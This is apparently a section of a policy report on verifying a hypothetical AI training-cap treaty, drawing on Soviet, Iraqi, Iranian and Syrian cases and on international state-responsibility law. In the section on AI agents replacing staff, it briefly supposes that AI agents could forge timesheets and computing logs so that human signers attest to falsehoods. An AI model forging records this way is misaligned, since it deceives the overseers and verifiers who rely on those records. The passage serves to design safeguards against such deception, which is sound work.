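### Two Soviet witnesses

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful test because it was large, it violated a treaty and its managers had to lie to foreigners about it. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, the agency's first deputy chief, left in 1992 and described the programme in a memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). The memoir is the only source for many of the conversations below, and Alibek had obvious reasons to present his own conduct well.

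According to Alibek and Handelman, no scientist or technician defected from Biopreparat in its first fifteen years. Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993) reports that it had 25,000 employees in the 1980s. If all of them had known the secret throughout those fifteen years, a single defection in that time would imply a p of roughly 0.0003% a year, close to Grimes's lowest estimate. But many employees presumably knew little. If only one in a hundred understood what the agency was for, p would be about 0.03%, still far too low for 15 extra people to worry Marland.

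Pasechnik told Urban that he had learned the programme's aims from top-secret documents, and that staff at his institute had worked on tularaemia, a debilitating and sometimes fatal disease, and later on plague. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains to study how the real agents would behave. Alibek and Handelman add that the institute worked on spreading germs from cruise missiles, but that Pasechnik took no part himself in producing weapons. In October 1989 he travelled to France on business and did not come home. He gave details of the programme to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and by the end of the year the British and American ambassadors had confronted Moscow with new information.

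Pasechnik's disclosure was very valuable, but it gives premise 3 little support. He told Urban that he left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it, so he became a witness without having to be ordered to lie. He knew about the weapons, but he said he learned only after defecting that the programme violated a treaty. That puts him outside the circle of knowledge as the argument defines it.

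Alibek resembles the signer in the argument much more closely. From 1988 he was in charge of preparing Biopreparat for foreign inspections. By then the agency had a manual of every question an inspector might ask, such as what a room was for, and employees had to memorise the replies. When American and British experts came in January 1991, Alibek escorted them. At one site a visitor noticed dents in the walls of an explosives test chamber. The prepared answer was that the staff used explosives to test defences against germ attacks, but the scientist on duty forgot it and said builders had made the dents with hammers.

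The lying does not seem to have troubled Alibek much at the time. In his memoir, he recalls telling the visitors that Biopreparat's chief was too busy to meet them: "That was our first lie, but I enjoyed telling it." He already thought the weapons programme should end, but he still deceived the visitors as well as he could.

A different falsehood helped to change his mind. In December 1991, Alibek inspected four American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the Americans no longer had a biological weapons programme. His chief and a colleague then added a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the visit had proved the opposite. Alibek calls this the last straw and says he resigned from Biopreparat over it. This is the best evidence in the Soviet case that an official lie can turn an insider into a witness, but he already had other reasons to go. The Soviet Union had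 just ceased to exist, and he had left the army in January. He fled only later in 1992, after noticing signs of surveillance and turning down an offer to run a similar programme in Kazakhstan. He then gave American officials what he describes as their first comprehensive picture of the Soviet programme.

Alibek also describes someone who signed a false statement and stayed in his job. In early 1990 Biopreparat drafted most of the Soviet reply to the British and American complaint. The reply declared that the country was complying fully with the convention. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, would not approve the draft, so Alibek took it to a deputy minister, Viktor Karpov. Karpov read it, told Alibek he knew that "none of what's written here is true," and signed it. The reply was a declaration by the state, not a personal attestation, but Karpov's position was much like Dahl's. If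 the memoir is accurate, Karpov and Alibek both already knew the reply was false, so the signature created no new witness. Alibek, who had brought Karpov the draft, eventually told the story.

### People who kept quiet

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that outsiders learned about the programme from people in its civilian part. Some defected, and others stayed in Russia and talked after the Soviet Union collapsed. None of the military officers and officials who ran the offensive programme has spoken or written about it, except to deny it or its purpose. The people most responsible have therefore said the least, as we would expect if the objection about shared guilt is right. They may also have been more loyal to begin with, or had more to lose.

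The denials sometimes continued after the official policy behind them had ended. In December 1992, months after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed, Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute. Its new director insisted that it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, but another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe him. The director's lie had reached someone who knew better and was willing to say so, which is how premise 3 is supposed to work. By then, though, a scientist probably had much less to fear from talking to a foreign reporter than in 1985.

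Other states have kept large weapons programmes secret for years. Besides South Africa, *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* discusses Iraq, whose nuclear programme was much larger than American officials believed when they bombed it in 1991, and India, whose 1998 nuclear test American officials first learned about from CNN. Both deceptions also involved thousands of people, although the United States knew that the two governments wanted nuclear weapons. These examples show that a rival government can lack the information it needs even when many people know about a programme. They don't prove that nobody talked, since an informant may have reached an intelligence agency in private or failed to convince it.

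Pasechnik and Alibek both talked after leaving their country, as did Husayn Kamil, who fled Iraq in 1995, and Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. Marland will presumably try to keep its signers at home, and if it can't, it can still keep their families there. Pasechnik's wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow when he failed to return from France. Alibek writes that a friend in the KGB, the Soviet security service, told him he would never get permission to leave with his family, so he concluded that they would have to sneak out.

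A treaty could require signers to deliver their statements in person in a neutral country, and to bring their families. This would probably raise p more than adding five more signers who could never travel. Marland would object, correctly, that this invites its officials to defect.

### When AI agents replace staff

Building a frontier model now usually takes a lot of people. Author lists on technical papers are a rough guide to how many. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 has about 200, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. These lists include people who worked on small parts of a model and would not need to know how large the training run was. They also leave out others who might know, such as builders and electricians. A secret project could manage with far fewer people than a company that is also preparing a product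 for sale.

If 200 people did know about Marland's run, additional signers would hardly affect the chance that someone talks. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one of the 200 would talk within three years is already above 99%. With p at Grimes's lowest estimate, that chance is about 0.2%, and five more people would barely raise it.

Signers would matter more if AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took over most of the engineering. Suppose Marland then needs only two engineers and three officials. At 1%, the chance of a disclosure within three years drops to 14%, and the ministry can choose all five people for their loyalty. If the treaty requires signatures from five more people who learn the truth, the chance rises to 26%. Automation could not reduce the number of signers, because the treaty would fix that number and require each signer to be human.

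Required signatures could set a minimum number of human witnesses. The parties could also require a company to provide more signers as its technical staff shrank.

This minimum is only useful if the signers know the truth, and automation makes it easier to deceive them. An AI agent could forge Tern's timesheets and computing logs, so no human forger would know about the deception. Five people would still sign, but they would have nothing to disclose. To prevent that, the signers would need to check the records against something the ministry's agents cannot rewrite, such as power readings from a meter the verifier controls.

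## What an order to lie leaves on paper

Dahl and the official who visited may both stay silent. Premise 4 is that the order to lie leaves records, which investigators can obtain even if everyone involved stays loyal. Their value depends on what they can prove and on whether a careful government would write anything down.

### What each record could prove

To prove that Marland's government lied, investigators have to show that Dahl's statement was false, that someone in the government knew this before 31 March, and that the government got Dahl to sign anyway. A single document is unlikely to prove all three.

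| Record | What it could prove | About whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signed statement | Dahl made a specific claim on a specific date | Dahl | Whether Dahl knew it was false, and whether anyone gave an order |
| Drafts with corrections | Who shaped the wording | The editors, at Tern or the ministry | Whether the editors knew about the run |
| The instruction to sign | The government wanted the signature | The sender and anyone who received a copy | Whether the sender knew the statement was false |
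| Legal advice | Someone saw a legal problem and described the facts to a lawyer | Whoever asked for the advice | Whether they followed it |
| Agreed answers for inspectors | Several people prepared the same story | The authors and the staff who learned it | Whether the story was false |
| Payments, threats or promises of immunity | Dahl had a reason to sign other than believing the statement | Whoever paid, threatened or promised | What the payment was for |

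Most of these documents have innocent versions. Honest companies coach their staff before inspections, and a message telling Dahl to sign by 31 March could be an ordinary reminder. The message becomes strong evidence if investigators also find a February progress report on the run addressed to the same official. A promise of immunity is harder to explain innocently, because someone who signs a true statement does not need protection from a charge of lying. A script for answering inspectors is most damaging if it gives both the real purpose of a room and the purpose staff should claim.

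### Checking that a record is genuine

Marland will probably call any damaging document a forgery, and a rival state might really forge one. Investigators can ask who has held the document since it was written, whether the paper or file data fits its date, and whether the people it names held the posts it gives them at the time. The best check is often a detail that a forger was unlikely to know and that somebody can confirm independently. If a memo gives the address of an unregistered building and inspectors find Tern's chips there, the memo is probably genuine.

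Investigators can also check documents and witnesses against each other. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, did this with captured officials. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its final report, describes how analysts used translated procurement papers to verify the testimony of the minister for military industry. They also showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a captured document about his role in allocating oil contracts, and he then gave them details of the corruption. The official who visited Dahl might also talk if shown the immunity letter.

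Dahl's signature needs much less checking. The verifier received it from Marland on a known date and has kept it since, so Marland can hardly claim that someone forged it. It also shows investigators whose messages to search and for which weeks. If they find a February note to Dahl about the run, they can show that Dahl lied on 31 March.

A general denial from a foreign ministry is harder to use as evidence of intent. Dozens of people may have contributed to it, and the spokesperson may have believed it. Investigators would first have to work out whose knowledge mattered.

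### What Soviet officials wrote down

The papers of Vitaly Kataev are an unusually detailed record of a government preparing to lie about a treaty. Kataev was a rocket designer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974. He later became one of two deputies to Lev Zaikov, who sat on the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and oversaw the military-industrial complex. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) describes handwritten journals and thousands of pages of documents, some fragments or drafts. For one meeting, Kataev kept the agenda, the attendance sheet and a short memo written afterwards.

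Some of the papers concern an anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk in 1979. A military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood, but Soviet officials insisted that the outbreak had natural causes, such as tainted meat. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a draft memorandum of 19 December 1989 that recorded a high-level decision to keep to this story. It also contained a hint of a link to the military site.

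On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to be slightly more open by sending 15 people a draft resolution. It proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military site, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister whom Alibek remembers signing a false reply to the West, gave way and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording."

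These memos show who blocked a more honest answer, which no foreign government could have learned from the public denials. But Yazov did not admit to any weapons, even in a secret memo to colleagues. Someone who found only that memo could mistake him for an honest minister. Investigators need several internal records because they can repeat the official lie.

### Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev

Britain and the United States protested after Pasechnik's defection. Hoffman dates the protest to 14 May 1990, citing detailed notes by Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The notes are more reliable than memory on this point. Alibek's memoir puts the protest before the end of 1989, while Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, puts it in mid-March 1990.

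On 15 May Zaikov sent a typed letter about the biological weapons programme to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had asked for it, and to Shevardnadze. He wrote that by 1985 the military had developed 12 weapon recipes and the means to use them. Hoffman considers the letter a very selective account and concludes from it that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to foreigners.

The letter is valuable mainly because of what Gorbachev and Shevardnadze said after it. Two days later, US Secretary of State James Baker raised the programme with Shevardnadze during a car journey. Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that he didn't think it could be so, but would check. On 8 June, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised it with Gorbachev. According to Hoffman's lecture slides, *The Dead Hand* (2011), Gorbachev answered that there were apparently facilities working in the field, "but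 not quite in this direction." In March 1991 he suggested to Baker that it might all be fantasy.

Without the letter, a historian could attribute these answers to ignorance. Leitenberg concludes from the Politburo's documents that Gorbachev certainly knew the country had an illegal offensive programme and repeatedly denied it.

The papers reveal less about Gorbachev's reasons. At a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Hoffman said that Gorbachev's closest aide had offered one explanation: the military promised Gorbachev that it would close the programme and never did. If Gorbachev believed that promise, he may have thought the programme he was hiding would soon end. Zaikov's letter can't settle whether he believed it, because the letter shows only what he was told.

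### Drafting the denial

Shevardnadze was due to answer Baker on 1 August 1990. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write his talking points, and both a draft and the final text survive.

In the draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), Shevardnadze was to say that the country had no biological weapons and that its political leaders had looked into its compliance with the convention. The final version, *Biological weapons*, keeps these claims and adds that the leaders had taken special decisions and instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. Both versions offer visits to any site the Americans had named, but the final one drops the statement that those sites had raised suspicions of a breach.

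The claim about special decisions may have been partly true. Leitenberg reports that the Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, and that the proposals were to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. That partial truth makes the pair of texts more useful to an investigator, because someone chose to mention decisions to comply in a statement that concealed a continuing violation. Neither text identifies who made the change, so an investigator would next look for the meeting's attendance sheet.

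Investigators could now make a fairly complete case about Shevardnadze. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze about the programme in May 1990, and in July a group of officials drafted his denial. In his memoirs Shevardnadze mentioned an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that lying is always unproductive.

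The case supports premise 4, but Shevardnadze was a minister who helped run the cover-up, whereas Dahl is a company officer acting under orders. The Soviet officials also had a practical reason to write, because several ministries had to agree on what to tell the Americans and officials were expected to get written approval. For example, the CPSU Politburo (1990) minutes for 16 May approve written directives for Baker's visit to Moscow and name the six officials who proposed them. Those minutes are about the talks in general, but they show that Soviet leaders routinely put diplomatic instructions in writing. Marland's ministry does not need anyone's agreement to send an official to see Dahl.

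### How the papers got out

Kataev died in September 2001. The Hoover Institution's archive at Stanford acquired his papers in 2002, according to its guide to the *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. Arms Control Wonk reports that the archive had only half of the collection at first, and that Hoffman arranged for the other half to leave Russia. Hoffman's 2009 book drew on the papers, and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published translations on 6 May 2010, almost twenty years after Zaikov's letter.

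This was possible because the Soviet Union collapsed and because one official, Kataev, habitually kept papers. The Russian state has not opened its files, and Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that all documents from the time about the offensive programme were still classified. Without Kataev's papers, historians might have only Yeltsin's admission and the memories of people like Alibek.

### Governments that give orders by speaking

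Saddam Hussein's government worked differently. The Iraq Survey Group's final report, by the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (2004), warns against expecting extensive documents recording Saddam's decisions about weapons. He let subordinates argue and often never announced a view, so they had to guess what he wanted. The report concludes that failing to find such documents "is not meaningful one way or the other." In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group reports finding no written strategy for reviving Iraq's weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but judges that Saddam's lieutenants knew this was his goal from long association with him and from occasional spoken directions.

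This is a serious objection to premise 4. Marland sent an official to Dahl in person, and the simplest explanation is that it wanted nothing in writing.

Some arithmetic shows how much the objection matters. Suppose investigators start out thinking it equally likely that the ministry ordered Dahl to lie and that Tern acted alone. Let q be the chance that they would find a written order if the ministry had given one in some form. If they search and find nothing, the probability that there was an order falls from 50% to

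(1 − q) / (2 − q)

In a country that writes everything down and keeps it, q might be 80%, and an empty search lowers the probability to about 17%. In a country like Saddam's Iraq, q might be 5%, and the probability only falls to about 49%. A genuine written order would be nearly conclusive in both countries. So the objection shows that investigators will often find nothing, and will learn little when they do. This is also bad for Marland, because a government known for spoken orders can't clear itself by opening its files.

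If investigators never count missing papers in a government's favour, they can suspect an innocent one indefinitely. The Survey Group's report notes that analysts before the war had identified weapons in Iraq that were not there.

Most governments probably fall somewhere between these two. Zilinskas describes how Soviet officials would learn that "there is an opinion" at the top in favour of some policy and then carry it out without question. This resembles Saddam's Iraq, but the Soviet leadership also issued a top-secret written edict in 1971 ordering the creation of Biopreparat. A large organisation needs budgets and job descriptions, which are hard to convey through hints. Even in Iraq, where the ruler's own wishes stayed off paper, the Survey Group recovered plenty of procurement records.

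### Whether a required signature forces anyone to write

The attestation rule guarantees only one written record, the attestation itself. An official can visit Dahl and give the order in a few sentences, and the ministry may have nothing to file except a travel claim.

Fixing the wording in the treaty prevents evasive answers, but it also makes the lie easier to arrange without paperwork. The Soviet officials needed two meetings and at least two versions of their reply because Baker had raised open-ended concerns. Dahl's sentence is already written, so the ministry does not need to draft anything or consult a lawyer about the phrasing, and two of the records in the table may never exist.

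A verifier that wants more written evidence should therefore ask for more than a signature. The duty to inquire would help, because someone in the government would have to answer Dahl's requests for missing records. The verifier could also ask Dahl a few unpredictable questions each quarter. To control the answers, the ministry would have to see the questions, decide what Dahl should say and get the reply back before the deadline. It could do this by telephone, but would risk mistakes, particularly if several signers had to give matching answers.

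A false story is more likely to be written down when more people have to tell it. One official can brief one officer from memory, but if the treaty requires signatures from ten people at three companies, the officials who brief them will be tempted to write down the agreed story. Biopreparat's manual of answers for inspectors is a large-scale example.

Signers may also want something in writing for their own protection. Dahl has only an official's word that there will be no consequences, and the official could deny the conversation. If officers in Marland can safely make requests of a ministry, it would be sensible for Dahl to ask for a letter. In a harsher state the request might look like disloyalty, so Dahl would be more likely to write a private note and hide it. A private note is weaker evidence than a ministry letter, because Dahl could have written it later to shift the blame.

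Premise 4 is plausible for a government that works through committees and a treaty that requires signers to do more than sign. It is weak where a ruler's wishes are passed on by word of mouth and the signer only has to copy out a sentence.

### The Iranian nuclear archive

Investigators can also steal records. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and more than a hundred computer discs. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented some of the material in April. Most of it concerned the Amad Plan, a nuclear weapons project that Iran had halted in 2003. In 2015 Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had never run a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive.

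Iranian officials called the archive a fabrication and a rehash of old accusations. They had an obvious motive, but the complaint deserved to be taken seriously, since Israel was Iran's enemy, had sole control of the documents after the theft and chose which ones to publish. Israel responded by showing the material to allied governments, the IAEA and some outside experts. The most useful check came in 2020, when inspectors took samples at two undeclared sites, reportedly following leads from the archive, and found uranium particles at both that Iran had not accounted for. Planting those particles would have been harder for a forger than copying the style of an Iranian memo.

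Most of the published documents are about designing a weapon, so they show that Iran's denial was false but not how officials prepared it. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that some of the papers showed senior Iranians circulating confidential IAEA documents and preparing cover stories for the questions they expected. Premise 4 predicts such records, and these arose without any requirement for a personal signature. As with the Soviet talking points, officials wrote them because they had to answer detailed questions from outsiders.

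### Syria since the fall of Assad

In 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to give up Syria's chemical weapons. It declared about 1,200 tons of toxic chemicals but hid some materials and facilities. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began working with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the global ban.

The largest find came in May 2026. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that inspectors found extensive documentation and undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The OPCW's latest public account is a 24 November 2026 speech by its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim,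 2026) reports that Dallafior told member states that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In early November, inspectors also identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

The bombs prove that Assad's government made a false declaration, but investigators need documents to find out who decided to omit them. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, quotes Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks. Sheikhani said that Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, covering how the programme made, stored and moved chemical agents, what individual staff did and who ordered attacks. That suggests at least some orders in Assad's Syria were written down. Sheikhani did not mention any instruction to falsify the declaration, which would bear most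 directly on premise 4, though one could still turn up in a collection that large.

Both reports come from Syria's state news agency, and the new government has a strong motive to blame the old one. The inspectors can test some of the documents by visiting the places they describe. They can also give more weight to papers they found themselves in May than to papers the government selected.

Personal attestations would have made the search easier. The Syrian declaration was a statement by the state, so investigators have to reconstruct who contributed to it. If the director of each research centre had signed for that centre every year, investigators would have a list of names and dates to search for in the 100,000 documents.

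### How long the records took to appear

| Case | The lie | When the records came out | Delay | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Shevardnadze's denial to Baker, August 1990 | Hoffman's book, 2009 | 19 years | The Soviet collapse, and an official who kept papers |
| Iran | Denial to the IAEA, 2015 | Netanyahu's presentation, April 2018 | Under 3 years | Theft by a foreign intelligence service |
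| Syria | Incomplete declaration, 2013–14 | OPCW discoveries, from May 2026 | About 12 years | A new government |

Outsiders knew a good deal about the Soviet programme from Pasechnik and Yeltsin's admission before the records appeared. But evidence of who knew and who wrote the denial, which is the evidence expected under premise 4, took nineteen years to appear. The Iranian delay is short only because the lie in the table is late. The documents were about 15 years old when Israel took them.

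None of the governments that lied in these cases handed over the records. Marland's training run takes three months, so a verifier that has to wait for a coup or a burglary will learn the details long after the model has gone into use. The cases also leave out every government whose records never came to light, so the typical delay is probably longer than the delays in the table.

A treaty could shorten the wait by securing records before anyone has a reason to hide them. With each signature, Dahl could deposit with the verifier a sealed copy of the search notes, to be opened only if evidence of a violation emerges. For files too sensitive to leave the country, Tern could deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that stops matching if anyone changes them. The verifier couldn't read Tern's computing logs from the hash, but it could later check whether the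 logs Marland produced were the ones that existed on 31 March. Russia's alteration of its anti-doping laboratory's databases shows that a state may well edit records before releasing them. Neither deposit would record the official's conversation with Dahl, but either would make it riskier for Marland to rewrite the files afterwards.

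## When a company's breach becomes an act of the state

Premise 5 is that the ministry made the falsehood Marland's own deliberate act by ordering Dahl to sign. If investigators have the message giving that order, they know who was behind the lie, which is attribution in the ordinary sense. Legal attribution matters too, because other governments can claim reparations from Marland, or lawfully retaliate against it, only for a breach that the law treats as Marland's own.

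The rules come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001 and published with a commentary. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

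### Whose conduct counts as the state's

A state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do, but under Article 4, anything that a ministry, court, parliament or individual official does in an official capacity is an act of the state, whatever the official's rank. The visit to Dahl is therefore Marland's act even if the official who made it was very junior. Under Article 7, a state also answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so Marland could not avoid responsibility by calling the official a rogue. It would have to show that the visit was purely private, for instance that the official owned shares in Tern and asked Dahl for a favour as a friend.

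Article 5 extends the rule to non-government bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. Training a model looks more like selling tickets. Dahl's signature is a closer case, because Marland's law would presumably require it, but the Commission describes Article 5 as narrow. The law has to confer public authority, and a duty to file a form is ordinary regulation.

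The parties could change this by making compliance officers public certifiers under national law. Any false certificate would then be an act of the state, even if Tern's chief executive had demanded it without the ministry's knowledge. Legal claims would be easier to bring, but attribution would no longer distinguish a lying company from a lying government, which is the purpose of the argument about forced lies.

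The most useful rule for Marland's case is Article 8, which treats private conduct as an act of the state if the people involved were acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Mačák treats these as three separate standards, and the International Law Commission agrees that any one of them is enough. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the particular conduct that broke the law.

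A company's conduct is not attributed to a state merely because the state owns the company. The Commission cites a case in which Iran's state-owned oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the same tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran because the state had used its control to get a specific result. So even if Marland owned all of Tern, investigators would still need evidence that Marland had used its control to direct this particular training run.

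Finally, under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the event by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own.

### How much control is enough

The International Court of Justice set the leading test in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had funded and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but would not attribute their abuses to it without proof that it had "effective control" of the operations during which they occurred. The contras could have committed the abuses without American control, even though they depended heavily on American help.

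In 1999 the appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". Under it, a state must help plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as pay for them, but need not control each one. The International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding an individual's guilt and which laws of war applied, so the two courts were answering different questions.

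The International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Serbia had given those forces a great deal of money and equipment. The Court asked whether Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled the operation in which the killings happened, and found that Bosnia had not proved it. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, a note from the American Society of International Law, reports that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention but was not liable for committing genocide. The breaches were failing to prevent the massacre and failing to punish those responsible.

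The Court also considered whether the Bosnian Serb forces were so completely dependent on Serbia that they were in effect one of its organs, and decided they were not. This test is a possible alternative to Article 8, but it may be hard to use. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2025), in *State Outsourcing of Information Operations*, complains that nobody knows what "complete dependence" means.

On these precedents, Marland would not become responsible for Tern's run merely by giving the company subsidies, chips or military contracts. Even a lawful instruction might not be enough, for example if the ministry told Tern to produce the world's best model by April and Tern decided by itself to exceed the cap. The International Law Commission holds that a state giving lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A ministry could exploit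 this by setting a target that it knew nobody could meet within the cap. Investigators would then need to show that the ministry knew this.

The order to Dahl raises fewer difficulties because it concerns one act on one date, and the official told Dahl exactly what to do. If investigators can prove the order, the false statement is an act of Marland under Article 8, and they can ignore the debate about degrees of control.

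### Attributing the lie without the run

In the original version of the case, the ministry ordered both the run and the denial, so both acts are Marland's. But investigators have to prove each order separately, and the message to Dahl proves only the order to deny the run.

Tern might instead have broken the cap alone. In this version, the ministry finds out in the last week of March and fears for the country's reputation. To cover up the breach, it sends the same official to Dahl with the same message. Dahl's statement is Marland's act, as before, but the run is still Tern's. An investigator who had only the message and the signed form could not tell which version was true.

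| What investigators can prove | The training run | Dahl's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry ordered both the run and the signature | Marland's act | Marland's act |
| Tern started alone; the ministry found out, told it to continue and ordered the signature | Tern's at first, then Marland's | Marland's act |
| Tern finished alone; the ministry found out and ordered the signature | Tern's act | Marland's act |
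| Tern acted alone, and its chief executive made Dahl sign | Tern's act | Tern's act |
| The ministry ordered the run and kept Dahl ignorant | Marland's act | Dahl's own sincere statement |

Premise 5 therefore holds in law only as the report has worded it. The order makes *the falsehood* the state's act, but not necessarily the violation. A ministry's order to lie may be a good reason to suspect that it ordered the run as well, but whether it did is a question of evidence that the rules of attribution do not answer.

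Attributing the lie to Marland is also useless unless the lie breaches an obligation Marland owes. A treaty might require officers to sign truthfully and states to respect the cap, without forbidding states to interfere with the officers. Lawyers could argue that ordering a false signature breaches the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, but an express rule would be much safer. The treaty could forbid any party to order, pressure or reward a false attestation. The official's visit would then itself be a breach by a state organ, with no need to rely on Article 8. Marland also could not defend itself by passing a secrecy law that required Dahl to sign, because under Article 3 a state's own law cannot make a breach of international law lawful.

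The chip register that Marland's government submits is also false, because it omits the roughly 640 chips in the unregistered building. A ministry's declaration is an act of the state under Article 4, whether or not anyone forced Dahl to sign anything. Other governments could therefore already hold Marland responsible for a false statement without the attestation rule.

The forced signature is mainly evidence that Marland knew about the run. Marland can plead ignorance for the officials who compiled the register, who may never have heard of the building, but not for an official who knew about the run and told Dahl to deny it. How much this matters legally depends on whether Marland's knowledge is relevant under the applicable rule.

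### Whether hiding a breach adopts it

In the cover-up, Article 11 is the other possible basis for attributing the run to Marland. The leading case began in November 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as an act of Iran, even though Ayatollah Khomeini had reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening. At that stage, Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed this policy. The Court held that their approval and the decision to prolong the occupation turned it into an act of Iran and made the militants Iran's agents.

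Marland's ministry also decides to protect a violation that somebody else began. But Iran publicly embraced the occupation, whereas Marland denies that the run took place. The International Law Commission requires adoption to be "clear and unequivocal", and distinguishes it from approving of what happened or admitting that it did. A secret denial is hard to fit into that description, since Marland is, if anything, disowning the run.

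There is some room for a counterargument, because the Commission accepts that adoption can be inferred from a state's conduct. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that a state may implicitly adopt private wrongdoing if it expresses approval and also helps the wrongdoing to continue. He is writing about online influence campaigns and has in mind states that express their support publicly. Suppose the ministry discovered Tern's run in February, congratulated the engineers, arranged more electricity and hid the building from inspectors. It would have approved of the run and helped it continue, but not publicly. A tribunal with the ministry's internal papers might be persuaded that this was adoption, but it would be going further than the Court did in the 1980 Tehran case.

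Investigators would usually have a simpler argument. If the ministry told Tern to continue the run, that was an instruction, and Article 8 covers the run from that day. If the run had already finished, the ministry could not have prolonged it, and concealing it looks like a separate wrong.

Marland's later use of the model may matter more than the concealment. In the Lighthouses arbitration of 1956, a tribunal held Greece liable for breaking a concession agreement. Crete had begun the breach while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, and Greece had endorsed and continued it after acquiring the island. If Marland's army deployed Tern's model, other states could argue that Marland had similarly adopted Tern's breach. The comparison would be stronger if the treaty also banned the use of models trained above the cap, but then the army's use would be a breach by a state organ anyway.

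Secrecy again makes it hard to compare Marland with Israel after the capture of Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official whom a group of Israelis seized in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the state was involved. The International Law Commission suggests that a state's later adopting an act as its own can settle doubts about whether it instructed the people who carried it out. Israel tried Eichmann publicly, but a state that wants to keep its model secret gives investigators no such act to rely on.

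### Failing to prevent or report the run

Marland can be responsible for covering up Tern's run even if the run itself was not an act of the state. States are responsible for failing to act as well as for their actions. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in Albanian waters, because Albania knew, or must have known, about the mines and had warned nobody. The court did not need to decide who had laid them. Similarly, a treaty could require Marland to supervise its developers and report any breach it discovered, and Marland would violate that duty by hiding Tern's run.

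This is a lesser charge, and the remedy may also be smaller. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because it could not be sufficiently sure that Serbian action would have averted it. Marland could make a similar argument if it learned of the run only on the last day. But that argument would not excuse the order to Dahl, since nobody else caused the order.

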